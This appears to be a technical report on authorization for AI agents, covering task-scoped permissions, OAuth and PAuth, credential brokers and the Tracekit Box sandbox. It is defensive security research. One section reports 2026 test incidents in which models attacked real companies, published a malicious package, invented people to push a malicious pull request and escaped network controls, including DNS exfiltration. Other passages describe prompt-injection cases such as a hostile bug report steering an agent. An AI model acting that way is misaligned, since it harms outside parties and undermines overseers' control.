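A maintainer might reject this pull request, but the sandbox may hold more than one token. Many platforms rely on standing credentials, which stay valid and available whether or not the current task needs them. If all four sandboxes in the four-task example receive the same standing credentials, the number of task-permission pairs rises from 10 back to 28.

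### The confused deputy

The site in this example checked the agent's authority, but the request originated with a stranger. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes the same mistake at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on shared computers.

Tymshare kept a compiler in a system folder that also held the company's billing records. The company let the compiler write files there to collect statistics on how customers used the programming language. Customers could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one of them gave the name of the billing file. Because the compiler had permission to write in the folder, the operating system let it overwrite the billing records.

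No part of the system had malfunctioned. Hardy explains that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the company that installed it. It was supposed to use the customer's authority for debugging output and the company's for statistics, but it could not specify which one the operating system should apply.

Tymshare's engineers added a command for switching between the two. They soon found that some programs needed more than two kinds of authority, and that programs needed authority for more than files. The rules for opening a file became so complicated that Hardy once counted fourteen "ands" and "ors" in them.

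Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a resource and let the holder use it. They are unrelated to the Linux capabilities that Docker withholds from containers. A customer would give the compiler a capability for the output file instead of the file's name. Since the customer has no capability for the billing file, they can't trick the compiler into writing to it.

In task B, the agent is in the compiler's position and the person who wrote the bug report is in the customer's. That person has no authority to use the platform's token but can get the agent to use it, just as the customer got the compiler to overwrite a file that the customer had no right to change. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) treat prompt injection as a way of bypassing authorization, in which untrusted text causes the agent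 to act with the user's authority. They argue that the agent must hold a valid credential and that the right person must also have authorized this particular action for this task.

Capabilities would solve the problem in task B, because an agent with no capability for opening pull requests can't open one. They would help less in task A. A user could misdirect only where Tymshare's compiler wrote its output, but the text a language model reads can also change what it writes. If a hostile package's documentation leads the agent to add a harmful line to its fix, the agent will send that line using a capability it is supposed to have.

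### Four decisions that isolation doesn't make

Somebody has to decide whose request the agent is carrying out, which resources it may use, what it may do with them and where the data may go. For the two example tasks, reasonable answers might be:

| Decision | Task A: fix a failing test | Task B: summarise bug reports |
|---|---|---|
| Whose request is it? | The developer's | The developer's, and never a report author's |
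| Which resources may it use? | One repository, the package registry and the model API | The project's bug reports and the model API |
| Which operations and values are allowed? | Install approved packages and open one pull request that changes relevant files | Read only |
| Where may data go? | The model API, the package registry and the pull request | The model API and the developer |

AWS warns that AgentCore, which normally gives each session its own microVM, "does not enforce session-to-user mappings". The customer's own software has to record which user owns each session and check every request against that record. If the software instead accepts any session identifier that a browser sends, one user can reach another's session even though the microVM is working as designed. For example, if Ben obtains Alice's identifier and submits it, his request goes to her microVM, where the agent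 has her files and may still have her conversation in its context.

AgentCore also has a setting that lets the customer's software specify which user a request is for. AgentCore doesn't verify that name, so one logged-in user might be able to impersonate another. For most production systems, AWS recommends using signed tokens from an identity provider instead.

AWS advises customers to name specific resources in an agent's permissions. Its own command-line tool generates broad permissions, which AWS says are only for development and testing. AWS also says that an agent's role should have no more privileges than the people who can use the agent. Otherwise, an employee who isn't allowed to read the sales database could get the figures by asking an agent that is allowed to read it. This is the Tymshare problem again, and it can happen without a prompt injection.

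A token that lets an agent open a pull request may also let it delete a branch or publish a release. Even a token that only permits opening pull requests doesn't restrict what they contain. The receiving site handles a one-line correction to a function and a one-line change to the release script as the same operation with different values.

Two permissions that are harmless on their own can be harmful together. An agent that reads private server logs and posts to a public bug tracker may need both permissions, but it shouldn't copy the logs into the tracker. Checking each action separately could miss this. Surapani and colleagues recommend recording who passed authority to whom and where each piece of content came from, and checking both records before the agent acts.

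A sandbox can help enforce some of these answers, for instance by blocking every connection except the one to the model API, but it can't determine them, because they depend on what the user asked for.

### What happened in the 2026 tests

Several cybersecurity tests in 2026 show how much a model can do over an open connection. The four incidents Anthropic assessed in September all depended on an internet connection left open by mistake. In each exercise, a model had to break into a fictional target and find a hidden piece of text, but the models gained access to real organisations' systems.

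| Model | Runs | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | 1 | Broke into outside systems after it was unable to abort its task |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 4 | Attacked a real company with the same name as the fictional target and reached a database of real records |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 1 | Published the malicious package on PyPI and used credentials leaked by a system that installed it |
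| Internal research model | 1 | Scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application |

Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case as severe.

The first failure was in the network permissions, and no model had to break out of a container or a virtual machine. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) admits that the company had largely relied on the environment's configuration as its only layer of defence. Because the same outside partner built all four tests, The Next Web's *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models* blames the evaluation supply chain more than the individual models.

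That explains how the models reached the internet, but not why they attacked the systems they found there. In July, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to an operational failure than a failure of the models, which arguably had good reason to believe that everything was simulated. It had changed its mind by September, after its researchers re-ran Mythos 5 from various points in the transcript with stronger evidence that the systems were real. The model acknowledged the possible harm more often but behaved much the same, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

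Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It recognized that the company was real, but assumed it was part of the exercise, and so a permitted target, because the test network could reach it and the names matched. When the researchers added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the model went ahead much less often.

Nobody had told the models which systems they were allowed to attack. The original instructions said only that there was no internet access, which gave the models no guidance once they found a connection. Anthropic now asks its testing partners to state what is in scope and to write "You should not access the internet" instead of "You do not have internet access". This change is sensible but still relies on the model following instructions. Anthropic therefore also wants these tests to run without internet access by default and partners to check the sandbox before every test.

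The UK AI Security Institute's (AISI) *Incident Report* says that staff deliberately allowed internet access so that agents could download tools for a cybersecurity exercise. The agents ran in virtual machines, and none tried to break out. But in 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unauthorised actions against real people or organisations. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Mythos 5 and two by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

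In the most serious run, Mythos 5 sent a malicious pull request to a real open-source project and invented several people to argue for it. The maintainer rejected it, and AISI found no resulting harm. This resembles the attack on task B, except that the idea came from the model. The agents needed internet access to fetch tools, but that access also let them post messages and submit code.

More recent models may be less likely to behave this way. Kumari reports in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that Anthropic replayed the run from a point shortly before the attack. Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of replays, while three other models did so in 0% to 13%. In separate simulations of ordinary coding work, Anthropic found that Mythos 5 tried to leave its sandbox in 59% of runs, Claude Opus 5 in 15% and Claude Mythos 5.1 in none. Anthropic acknowledges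 that simulations may not predict what a model does in a real system.

The isolation did fail in related incidents at OpenAI. The company's models got around controls meant to keep them off the internet and compromised its own research systems and those of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

The incidents on real systems all came from tests that asked models to attack something, with safeguards against hacking reduced or turned off. AISI's 10 runs in 122 and the 83% of replays are therefore weak evidence of how often a coding agent would misbehave. But AISI's case does show that an agent can put people outside its virtual machine at risk without breaking out of it.

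### Would a properly configured sandbox be enough?

In TechRadar's *The AI escape is a red herring*, the chief executive of Coder, which sells development environments, argues that OpenAI's incident would have gone very differently with a properly configured sandbox. He also says that public disclosures are too thin to assess most of OpenAI's test environment, which makes his claim hard to check.

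He defines a sandbox using the Agent Sandbox Taxonomy, a scoring system published in March 2026 that covers seven areas: separation from the host, resource limits, files, network access, credentials, permitted actions, and logging. Credentials and permitted actions are matters of authorization. So he is arguing that good isolation and good authorization together would be enough, which is much easier to accept than the claim that isolation alone would be enough.

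The taxonomy's rule for data theft supports this reading. A sandbox counts as protected only if it scores at least 2 out of 4 on each of files, network access and credentials. Its score for separation from the host doesn't count, so a sandbox could use the best virtual machine available and still fail.

A sandbox can score highly on the taxonomy and still have the problem in task B. The taxonomy gives its top mark for credentials to designs that keep the secret out of the sandbox, such as a proxy that adds the token to outgoing requests. With this design, a hostile bug report can't be used to steal the token. But if the proxy adds the token to every request, the report can still get the agent to open a pull request. The taxonomy measures how firmly a sandbox enforces its rules, not whether those rules are right for the task.

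A sandbox with no internet access would have prevented the incident in AISI's test, but the agents needed to download tools. Allowing only a few approved sites might not have been enough if they included GitHub, where people both download software and submit pull requests. AISI plans to use finer network controls and monitoring that can block actions during a test.

The claim holds best for pure computation. Suppose the platform copies last month's sales figures into a sandbox with no network connection or credentials, and the agent's code draws a chart from them. The model can run outside the sandbox and send in only the code, so the sandbox doesn't need a connection to the model API. A malicious package could spoil the chart or waste processor time, but it couldn't send the figures to anyone or look up more of them. Octopus Deploy, which sells software for releasing applications, cites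 Intel's DeepMath as an agent that needs a place to run untrusted scripts. DeepMath solves mathematical problems, so its scripts should have little need for credentials.

A sandbox is enough here because the platform has already refused almost every permission. Someone still has to choose which figures to copy in and who receives the chart, but those decisions are simple and outside the agent's control. Task A can't work this way, because its purpose is to change something outside the sandbox.

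### Could access checks replace the sandbox?

Octopus Deploy argues nearly the opposite, that the word "sandbox" has little meaning for shared agents, which an organisation builds for a specific job. It distinguishes these from local agents, which run on one person's computer with broad access. A shared agent acts only through its tools, and those tools are usually ordinary web services that already check who may use them.

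In a well-built task B, the agent needs one tool for reading bug reports and never has to run code. If the tool cannot do anything else, a hostile report can spoil the summary but cannot make the agent open a pull request. Putting the agent in a microVM would add little, because there is no untrusted code to contain.

But the argument holds only if the tools check the right things. The site in the opening example did check access, and the token passed. Many services check only whether a credential is valid and permits the operation, so they will accept a request from task B that carries task A's token. Existing access rules protect a shared agent only if they account for which user the agent is working for and which task it is doing.

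The argument also fails for task A, because the agent runs programs in that task. An access check can approve or refuse the agent's request to run the project's tests. But once the tests start, their code can read files, search for tokens and open connections without going through the check again. NVIDIA's red team recommends controls at the operating system level because coding agents run arbitrary code by design.

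Octopus Deploy accepts that local agents benefit from sandboxes and that untrusted scripts need an isolated place to run. *Claude Agent Step security and compliance*, its documentation for a feature that runs Claude as a step in an automated process, says the strongest protection available comes from where the customer chooses to run the agent. It describes most of the other controls as policy gates, which contain mistakes but won't stop a determined attacker.

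### Permissions without isolation

Precise permissions are of limited use if one task can take another's credentials. Amazon's Elastic Container Service (ECS) lets customers give each group of containers a role with its own permissions and run several groups on one rented machine. *ECScape* (Haziz, 2025) demonstrated that a malicious container with few permissions could obtain the credentials of a more privileged container on the same machine. The Hacker News (2025) reported that an attacker could use the technique to read sensitive data and move further into a customer's cloud systems.

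Even if the roles were perfectly chosen, the malicious container could use its neighbour's permissions as well as its own once it had the neighbour's credentials. A stolen credential would still be valid, so a service that received it would have no obvious basis for refusing it.

According to Cyber Security News, AWS said containers on one machine implicitly trust each other unless the customer isolates them, and changed its documentation to warn about the risk. For stronger isolation, AWS recommends Fargate, a version of the service that runs each group of containers in its own microVM. Customers who keep using shared machines can run containers with powerful roles and containers with weak roles on separate machines.

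An escape to the host would be worse. Suppose the platform gives the four example tasks exactly the ten task-permission pairs they need, but runs them at the same time in ordinary containers on one machine. If a malicious package in task A uses a kernel flaw like Copy Fail to take over the host, the package can read the other three tasks' credentials from memory. Task A then has all seven permissions, although the platform granted it no more than three.

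Isolation also needs maintenance, which permissions can't replace. In November, AWS (2025) announced updates to runc, the program that starts most ordinary containers. Customers who ran ECS on their own rented machines had to update those machines, while Fargate automatically used the new version for containers launched after the update.

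## How can permissions be tied to a single task?

A platform can tie permissions to a task by working out what the task needs, recording those needs in a form software can check, and withdrawing the permissions when the task ends. The goal is least privilege, meaning a program or person should hold only the permissions their present work needs. Saltzer and Schroeder included it among their design principles for secure systems in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975).

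Thomas and Sandhu (1997), in *Task-based Authorization Controls (TBAC)*, proposed applying the principle to work that proceeds in steps. In their model, permissions switch on and off as a task progresses, instead of staying with a person until an administrator removes them. For example, a clerk might gain permission to issue a payment only after a manager has approved the invoice, and lose it once the payment has gone out.

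Most companies give each employee a role, such as accountant or engineer, with every permission the job might require. *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026) attributes this to the time and coordination it takes to change a person's permissions for every task. An agent's task usually arrives as text, so software can read it and choose the permissions almost immediately. The weakness is that an attacker may be able to influence the text.

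### A permission record for task A

Suppose the platform writes a record for task A, in which the agent fixes a failing test, before the agent starts work:

| Field | Entry for task A |
|---|---|
| Requester | The developer who asked for the fix |
| Task identifier | A unique number that appears in every credential and log entry for the task |
| Resources | One repository, the package registry and the model API |
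| Operations | Download packages, call the model, open a pull request |
| Limits | Approved packages only; one pull request, with no changes to release scripts or AGENTS.md |
| Expiry | When the pull request is open, or after two hours, whichever comes first |

Software outside the agent can then compare each of the agent's requests with the record. Task B's record would list only reading the bug reports and calling the model, so an attempt to open a pull request would fail even if a malicious bug report had prompted it.

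Surapani and colleagues describe a similar case. A user asks an assistant to summarise the week's meetings, and one invitation contains a request to send the user's salary details to an outside address. The task's permissions cover only reading the calendar, so the platform refuses both the salary lookup and the email, whether or not it recognises the invitation as an attack.

Limits are harder to write than operations. In another example from the paper, a user asks for the cheapest flight to Tokyo next Tuesday, and the record caps the payment at $1,500. The agent finds a flight for $847. The cap would block a $1,600 charge but allow a $1,400 one, even though the user asked for the cheapest flight. Similarly, Task A's record can keep the release script out of the pull request but can't specify the correct fix.

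The permissions a task needs also depend on how the agent plans to do it. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent that could write a report either by processing approved records locally or by sending a larger dataset to an outside analysis service. The outside service requires extra permissions, but the agent can do the task without it. The paper recommends that an agent first look for an adequate plan within the permissions it already has, and ask for more only if it can't find one.

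### What OAuth can and cannot express

Many online services already use a standard called OAuth to limit what other software can do. When an app asks to read someone's calendar, the calendar service shows that person a consent screen and, once they approve, gives the app an access token. The token's scopes list the kinds of operation it permits. Access tokens are usually bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them.

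*Beyond OAuth* (Sharma, Jiang et al., 2026) argues that scopes don't suit agents because they cover operations but not the values used in them. To have an agent send $100 to Bob, a user must let it make transfers in general, and the bank never learns the intended amount or recipient. A narrower scope, such as transfers up to $500, would help only a little. Each combination of amount, recipient and date would need its own scope, and some values aren't known when the user gives consent, such as a quarter of a bank balance that the agent hasn't looked up yet.

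Two published extensions to OAuth add some of what is missing. Token exchange lets a service trade one token for another to act for the same user at another service, but the new token still doesn't describe the task. Rich Authorization Requests (RAR) let software include structured details in a permission request, such as an amount, a recipient or a repository name.

RAR could express much of task A's record, including permission to open one pull request in one repository. But the site hosting the repository would have to understand those details, and Surapani and colleagues note that services have no shared vocabulary for them. Sharma and colleagues object that someone must also know every value in advance. A task with many dependent steps then becomes a series of approval requests, and users respond by switching on automatic approval. This objection is strong for payments that depend on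 earlier results but weaker for task A, where the pull request is the only lasting change outside the sandbox.

Standards for agents are still at an early stage. Surapani and colleagues reviewed their status as of 16 August 2026:

- OAuth 2.1, an update to the core standard, was still a draft.
- The Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common way of connecting agents to tools, builds on OAuth 2.1. Its July 2026 revision lets an agent start with few scopes and request more when an operation needs them. It covers only the connection between the agent's software and a tool server, and has no way to represent the task behind a request.
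- A draft called AI Agent Authentication and Authorization covers more of the problem than any other document, including how to preserve the user's context when one agent passes work to another. No working group had adopted it.

### Predicting permissions from the request

Someone still has to fill in the record for every task. Noyan tested whether a small language model could do this at a fictional company with six departments. The test used 600 synthetic requests, each with a label listing the fewest permissions it needed. There were 15 permissions in all, such as reading a database, making web requests and sending external email. The system grants a permission only if it passes three checks:

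- a role limit, which lists everything the employee's department may use;
- a classifier, which is a model that reads the request and predicts the permissions it needs;
- a set of prohibitions on risky combinations, such as reading a database and making web requests in the same task, with exceptions for departments whose work requires both.

Noyan trained the classifier on 500 of the requests and tested it on the other 100. To measure exposure, Noyan gave each permission one to three points according to its risk. Four permissions got three points each, eight got two, and three got one, so a task that received all 15 had an exposure of 12 + 16 + 3 = 31 points. Each method's score is the share of those points that it removed.

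| Method | Average points removed | Share of exposure removed | Tasks denied a needed permission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Role limit | 8.65 | 27.9% | 2% |
| Classifier | 26.11 | 84.2% | 21% |
| Role limit and classifier | 26.15 | 84.4% | 23% |
| Role limit, classifier and prohibitions | 26.15 | 84.4% | 23% |

Role limits removed relatively little because a department needs many permissions that a given task doesn't. Adding the classifier left an average of 4.85 points, only about half a point of which was for permissions the task didn't need.

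The 84.4% is a reduction in what an agent could misuse, not in the number of successful attacks. The baseline also makes the system look better, because it gives every task all 15 permissions, which a company that already uses roles wouldn't do. Compared with role limits alone, the classifier removed 78.3% of the remaining exposure.

A bigger problem, which Noyan acknowledges, is that the metric rewards the system for removing permissions the task needed. A system that granted nothing would score 100%. The classifier alone denied at least one needed permission in 21% of tasks. Adding the role limit improved the score by 0.2 percentage points, but only by removing a needed permission from each of two more tasks. In a real company, the affected tasks would fail or interrupt the user with a request for more access.

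Before running the experiments, Noyan set a standard for real deployment. The system had to deny a needed permission in fewer than 10% of tasks and reach a precision of at least 0.90. Precision is the share of granted permissions that were needed, averaged over the 15 permissions. Noyan varied how confident the small classifier had to be before it granted a permission, and compared it with Claude Haiku 4.5, a much larger general-purpose model.

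| Model and setting | Precision | Tasks denied a needed permission |
|---|---|---|
| Standard for deployment | At least 0.90 | Under 10% |
| Small model, strictest | 0.941 | 27% |
| Small model, recommended | 0.915 | 21% |
| Small model, most permissive | 0.832 | 16% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, strictest | 0.895 | 22% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, most permissive | 0.697 | 10% |

No setting met both conditions, partly because some permissions are too broad. A quarter of the small model's unneeded grants were for reading a database, a permission that covers both harmless and confidential tables. Noyan suggests splitting it by sensitivity. The denials were spread across 12 permissions, so they have no equally simple fix. With only 100 test tasks, the true denial rate could plausibly be between about 14% and 30%. Real requests may also be less tidy than synthetic ones.

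Still, the small model took about 14 minutes to train on one graphics processor and had higher precision than Haiku at every setting. It only has to read the user's request, so it may not need to become more capable as the agents it limits improve.

The prohibitions made no difference in the main test because the classifier never granted a forbidden combination, so Noyan also examined what would happen if an attacker bypassed the classifier. In that case, the prohibitions reduced exposure by 11.5% to 13.6% in three departments and not at all in the others. They also blocked 6% to 31% of legitimate tasks in those three departments, because the system removed one permission from each forbidden pair in advance, even when a task would never have used both. Blocking one permission only after the agent has used the other should avoid nearly all of these failures, but Noyan has not tested this.

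An attacker might also trick the classifier by changing the task description. If the description of task B appears to call for a pull request, the classifier may grant permission to open one. This could happen on a platform that builds descriptions partly from text written by strangers, just as the prompt for Cline's bug-sorting agent included the titles of bug reports. The platform should therefore choose permissions based on the developer's own request, before the agent reads anything else. Every request in Noyan's dataset was legitimate, so the study doesn't measure how well the classifier would resist manipulation.

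### Checking exact requests with PAuth

Noyan's classifier determines which kinds of operation a task may use. PAuth, which Sharma and colleagues propose as a replacement for OAuth scopes, also checks the values in each request. In the main example, a user asks an agent to pay a quarter of their Citi credit card balance from their Chase bank account if the balance is over $1,000.

1. The user digitally signs the text of the task, so the agent can't alter it unnoticed. The agent's software sends the signed text to both banks.
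2. A language model at each bank translates the task into a short program. The bank doesn't run this program. Conventional software uses it to work out which request the bank should receive. For Chase, this is a transfer to the user's Citi account of one quarter of the Citi balance, provided the balance is over $1,000.
3. The agent asks Citi for the balance. This matches the request that Citi derived from the task, so Citi replies with $1,200 and a signed record of what the figure is and how Citi produced it.
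4. The agent asks Chase to transfer $300 and attaches Citi's signed record.
5. Chase verifies Citi's signature, confirms that $1,200 is over $1,000, and divides it by four. The result matches the amount in the request and the recipient is correct, so Chase makes the payment.

If a prompt injection leads the agent to request $301 or name another recipient, Chase asks the user whether to allow the payment. Without Citi's signature, the agent could claim that the balance was $4,000 to justify a payment of $1,000.

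The same method can enforce a longer chain of conditions. In one test task, the agent had to find the cheapest item under $80, add it to a shopping cart and pay. The bank would release the money only with signed evidence that the item cost less than $80, that the agent had added it to the cart, and that the payment equalled the cart's total.

Sharma and colleagues tested PAuth on 100 tasks in banking, messaging, travel, office work and shopping. It accepted all the legitimate requests. The 634 adversarial requests changed a value, used an unrelated tool or skipped a condition. PAuth blocked all of them by having the server ask the user for approval, so a careless user could still let an attack through. At least 44 of the tasks required three or more requests, and with PAuth users didn't have to approve each one.

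The perfect acceptance rate depends on clear wording. One task originally told the agent to add a new colleague to the "necessary channels" on Slack, a workplace messaging service. The researchers reworded it to give the colleague's name and email address and specify two channels. With the original wording, PAuth accepted only 71 of the 100 tasks without asking the user.

The 634 blocked requests are less impressive than they sound, because once a server has correctly worked out which requests to expect, an exact comparison will reject almost anything else. The hard part is translating the task into those expected requests. GPT-4.1 translated every task correctly, and three other models made no mistakes on the smaller sets they received. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that these tasks were favourable and that harder ones might produce errors. They expect most errors to cause unnecessary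 requests for approval, because a server never accepts a request that it didn't derive from the task.

PAuth also requires users to review each task carefully before signing it. Each service has to see the full text of the task and use a language model, which cost between $0.002 and $0.038 per task in the tests. Services can adopt PAuth one at a time, but it can't protect a service that doesn't use it. An organisation can put a trusted proxy in front of such a service, although the protection then depends on the proxy.

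PAuth seems better suited to payments than to programming, because no server can work out the content of a bug fix from a request to fix a failing test. PAuth treats text that a language model has yet to write as an unknown value that matches nothing, so in task A it would ask the developer to approve the pull request. That is probably right, since someone should read the change anyway.

### General rules and changes during a task

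A company will usually want general access rules as well as permissions for each task. Sharma and colleagues give the example of a rule that caps an agent's payments at $500 each. If the user tells the agent to pay $100, the rule doesn't entitle the agent to pay $499. The cap is still useful when a user asks for too much or a task's permissions contain a mistake.

A general rule might forbid every agent from publishing a release, while the record for task A allows one pull request in one repository. Each request an agent makes should have to satisfy both. Noyan's role limits and prohibitions are general rules, and the classifier supplies the permissions for a particular task.

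An agent often discovers what it needs as it works, so its permissions may need to change during a task. Zhou and Zhang distinguish between filling in a detail and expanding a permission. Suppose the user has allowed the agent to send a report to a partner company's contact. The agent can fill in the contact's name, Alice, from a trusted directory. If it then reads a document containing a request to copy in Bob, adding him would expand the permission, so the agent needs approval from someone with the authority to add a recipient. Even if the document is accurate and relevant, its author can't expand the agent's permissions by writing a request in it.

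### Passing permissions to subtasks

An agent may divide its task among sub-agents. In task A, the main agent could ask one sub-agent to find the code change that broke the test and another to write the fix. The first needs to read the repository's history but doesn't need the token that opens pull requests. Passing on narrower authority than one holds is called attenuation.

*Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) proposes tokens whose permissions an agent can narrow before passing them to another agent. For example, an agent with access to a Google Drive account could give a sub-agent a token that only permits reading one project folder. The sub-agent could restrict the token further before passing it to its own sub-agents. The proposal builds on designs such as Macaroons, tokens whose cryptography lets a holder add restrictions but not remove them. The paper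 also suggests controlling which permissions an agent may pass on, since an agent can be good at a job without being a good judge of other agents.

Restrictions can disappear when software turns them into a credential. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one particular summary to Alice. The system records this limit correctly but then issues a credential with a general permission to send mail. The mail service can verify that credential and still deliver any message to anyone. Attenuation therefore works only if the restrictions reach a component that can interpret them and refuse the request.

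Sub-agents can also exceed a limit together even if each one obeys it. If a user authorises the purchase of one item and the agent gives two sub-agents a limit of one item each, the user may end up with two. Task A's limit of one pull request could fail in the same way. Zhou and Zhang recommend a shared count in which a sub-agent reserves a purchase before making it. The sub-agent has to check the count and reserve the purchase in one indivisible step, or two sub-agents could reserve the same item.

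Retries cause a similar problem. If a shop doesn't respond to an order, the agent may not know whether the purchase went through. The agent can put the same identifier on each attempt so the shop can recognise a repeat. But a language model may respond to the delay by changing its plan, perhaps by splitting the order or using a different tool, so the new attempt no longer looks like a repeat. Until someone confirms what happened, the system should count the item as possibly already bought.

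A shared count doesn't stop different actions that are harmful only when combined. Noyan's prohibitions cover a few known pairs of such actions. Surapani and colleagues found no mechanism that keeps the total information an agent gathers and uses within what its task requires.

Permissions should end with the task, but tokens usually expire after a fixed time. If an agent finishes a task in ten minutes, an attacker could use a stolen copy of its one-hour token for another fifty. If the task takes two hours, the same token expires halfway through. A platform can handle both cases by issuing short-lived tokens and renewing them only while the task is running.

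Permissions may also need to be revoked early, for instance if the developer cancels the task or the agent behaves suspiciously. Tomašev and colleagues recommend invalidating tokens all the way down the chain of sub-agents. For high-stakes work, they would issue permissions only when the agent needs them and, where appropriate, require a person's approval. They would allow standing permissions for routine, easily reversed work.

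Zhou and Zhang describe limits to revocation. Revoking access can stop an agent from reading more of a database, but it doesn't remove what the agent has already copied. It also can't recall an email that has arrived. A request the agent has already submitted may still go ahead unless the receiving service cancels it.

### Current systems pass on a credential but not a task

Surapani and colleagues propose seven requirements for agent authorization and use them to rate three designs: MCP with OAuth 2.1 inside a single organisation, Amazon Bedrock Agents (a managed platform from AWS), and an illustrative arrangement in which agents from two organisations work together.

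| Requirement | MCP with OAuth 2.1 | Bedrock Agents | Two organisations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace every action through a verified chain of people and agents | Partial | Substantial | None |
| State explicitly what authority the agent has received | Substantial | Partial | None |
| Narrow authority whenever it passes to another agent | None | None | None |
| Limit what an agent can achieve by combining permitted actions | None | None | None |
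| End authority when the task ends or changes | Substantial | Substantial | None |
| Check every action outside the model before it happens | Substantial | Substantial | None |
| Keep tamper-resistant records that identify who authorised each action | Partial | Substantial | None |

Even the designs rated "substantial" have large gaps. Bedrock can trace every action to an agent's role but not to the person who requested the work. Both Bedrock and the MCP design can make credentials expire at a set time, but this happens whether or not the task has finished.

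These systems pass on a credential but not a task. When one Bedrock agent calls another, it uses its role's permissions rather than a narrower version of what the user authorised. A service that receives the request can verify the role but can't tell whether the agent is fixing a test or summarising bug reports.

Surapani and colleagues based these ratings on specifications and product documentation and did not test live systems, so the ratings show what each design can represent, not how often it fails. The strongest arrangement they identify combines MCP's gradual requests for scopes, Bedrock's verified identities and logs, and an independent check on each action. For task A, that check would need access to the permission record, and the agent must not be able to bypass it.

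## How are task permissions enforced at the sandbox boundary?

A platform can enforce a task's permissions by routing everything that leaves the sandbox through a trusted service outside it. The service identifies the task behind each request, checks the request against that task's permission record, and forwards or refuses it. It has to run outside the sandbox because an agent that controls its own environment could rewrite the rules. For this reason, *Multi-Agent gVisor Isolation (MAGI)* (Perot and Chen, 2026) recommends keeping both the policy software and sensitive credentials out of the agent's sandbox.

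Egress is network traffic that leaves a sandbox, and an egress proxy is a service that relays or blocks it. An egress proxy that also adds real credentials to approved requests is a credential broker.

### Following task A's requests

A platform can give each sandbox its own connection to the service. When the platform assigns a sandbox to task A, it notes which connection belongs to that task, and the service applies task A's record to everything that arrives on that connection. The service shouldn't rely on the agent to say which task it is doing, because a prompt injection could change the answer.

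Task A's requests might go like this:

1. The package installer asks to connect to the package registry. The registry is in the record and needs no credential, so the service makes the connection.
2. The agent's software calls the model API. It has only a placeholder, a meaningless string where the API key would normally go. The service replaces the placeholder with the real key and forwards the request.
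3. An install script in one of the packages tries to upload the repository to a site that isn't in the record. The service refuses and returns an error. The script can't connect directly, because the sandbox has no other route out.
4. The agent asks to open a pull request. The service confirms that the repository is the right one and that task A hasn't already opened a pull request, then adds the token and forwards the request.

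For each request, the service logs the task identifier, the destination and the decision, but never the credential itself.

Two of task A's limits are harder to enforce this way. Allowing only approved packages requires either a registry that serves nothing else or a proxy that can read which package the installer requests. Keeping release scripts out of the pull request requires inspecting the changes, which Git normally compresses and uploads before the agent opens the pull request. Inspection is easier if the agent hands its changes to the platform, which can check and upload them itself.

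A list of permitted sites can also leave out something the task needs. Docker gives an example policy that allows only package sources, then warns that the policy would cut a coding agent off from its own model.

Several companies already offer credential brokers. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* says the web version of Claude Code keeps Git credentials and signing keys outside the sandbox. Cloudflare's *Secure credential injection and dynamic egress policies for Sandboxes* (2026) describes a broker whose rules can differ for each sandbox and change while the sandbox is running. A platform could use such rules to allow access to the package registry during installation and block it before the tests start.

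### Tracekit Box: a microVM with no network card

*Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes an open-source system that checks commands, connections and file changes. It runs each job in its own Firecracker microVM. The microVM has no network card and can communicate only with its host, over vsock, the direct connection that Kata Containers also uses. One channel carries commands in, another carries connection requests out, and a third delivers the starting configuration once.

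Before letting anything through, the host consults a separate program called the signer. The signer applies a policy and adds a digitally signed entry to the job's record. Code in the microVM cannot contact the signer.

#### Connections

The host looks up website addresses itself, which closes a path that many sandboxes leave open. A program can hide data in the names it looks up, because each query may travel to a server run by the name's owner. Ghosh cites a September 2026 OpenAI report in which an agent in a training sandbox used this method to reach an outside chatbot.

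If a site is on the job's list, the host checks its address, consults the signer and connects. Otherwise, the connection waits up to two minutes for a person to approve it. The host doesn't look up the site's name until the connection is approved, because the lookup itself could leak data.

Some addresses stay blocked even if the list allows them, including the cloud metadata address, where a rented machine can often obtain credentials for the renter's cloud account.

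#### Secrets

The operator ties each secret to particular sites and to one header, a labelled field at the start of a web request. For a GitHub token, the agent receives a placeholder beginning `tkbox_GH_`. The host substitutes the real token only when the placeholder appears in that header of a request to one of those sites. If the host finds the placeholder anywhere else in traffic it can read, it blocks the request. It also removes the real token from replies, in case a site repeats it.

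#### Changes to the code

Tracekit Box gives the agent a copy of the project without its Git history or credential files. When the job stops, the host saves the agent's changes as a patch. The operator then runs a command that submits every changed file to the signer, and the host writes to the real project only if the signer allows all of them.

Some files also need the operator's explicit permission, including automated build instructions and settings that could affect the next job. AGENTS.md is not one of these files, so enforcing task A's record would require an extra rule.

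An example workflow then splits the remaining work into separate jobs. The job that tests the agent's code has no secrets, and the job that can write to the repository runs none of the project's code. A malicious package still present during the tests would therefore have no token to steal.

### What the Tracekit Box tests show

Tracekit Box passed all 13 of its end-to-end checks, which ran the complete system on a machine with hardware virtualization. They confirmed, for example, that:

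- the microVM had no network card;
- the package installer could reach PyPI;
- the host refused a connection to the cloud metadata address;
- a secret worked in its assigned header but not in another;
- a file change reached the real project through the approval process.

Ghosh also wrote 15 fuzz targets, which are tests that feed software many unusual or malformed inputs. These led to nine findings, six of them in the egress proxy, and all have been fixed. In the most serious, the proxy could attach a real secret to an unusually written web request that named a site other than the approved one, while the log showed only the approved site.

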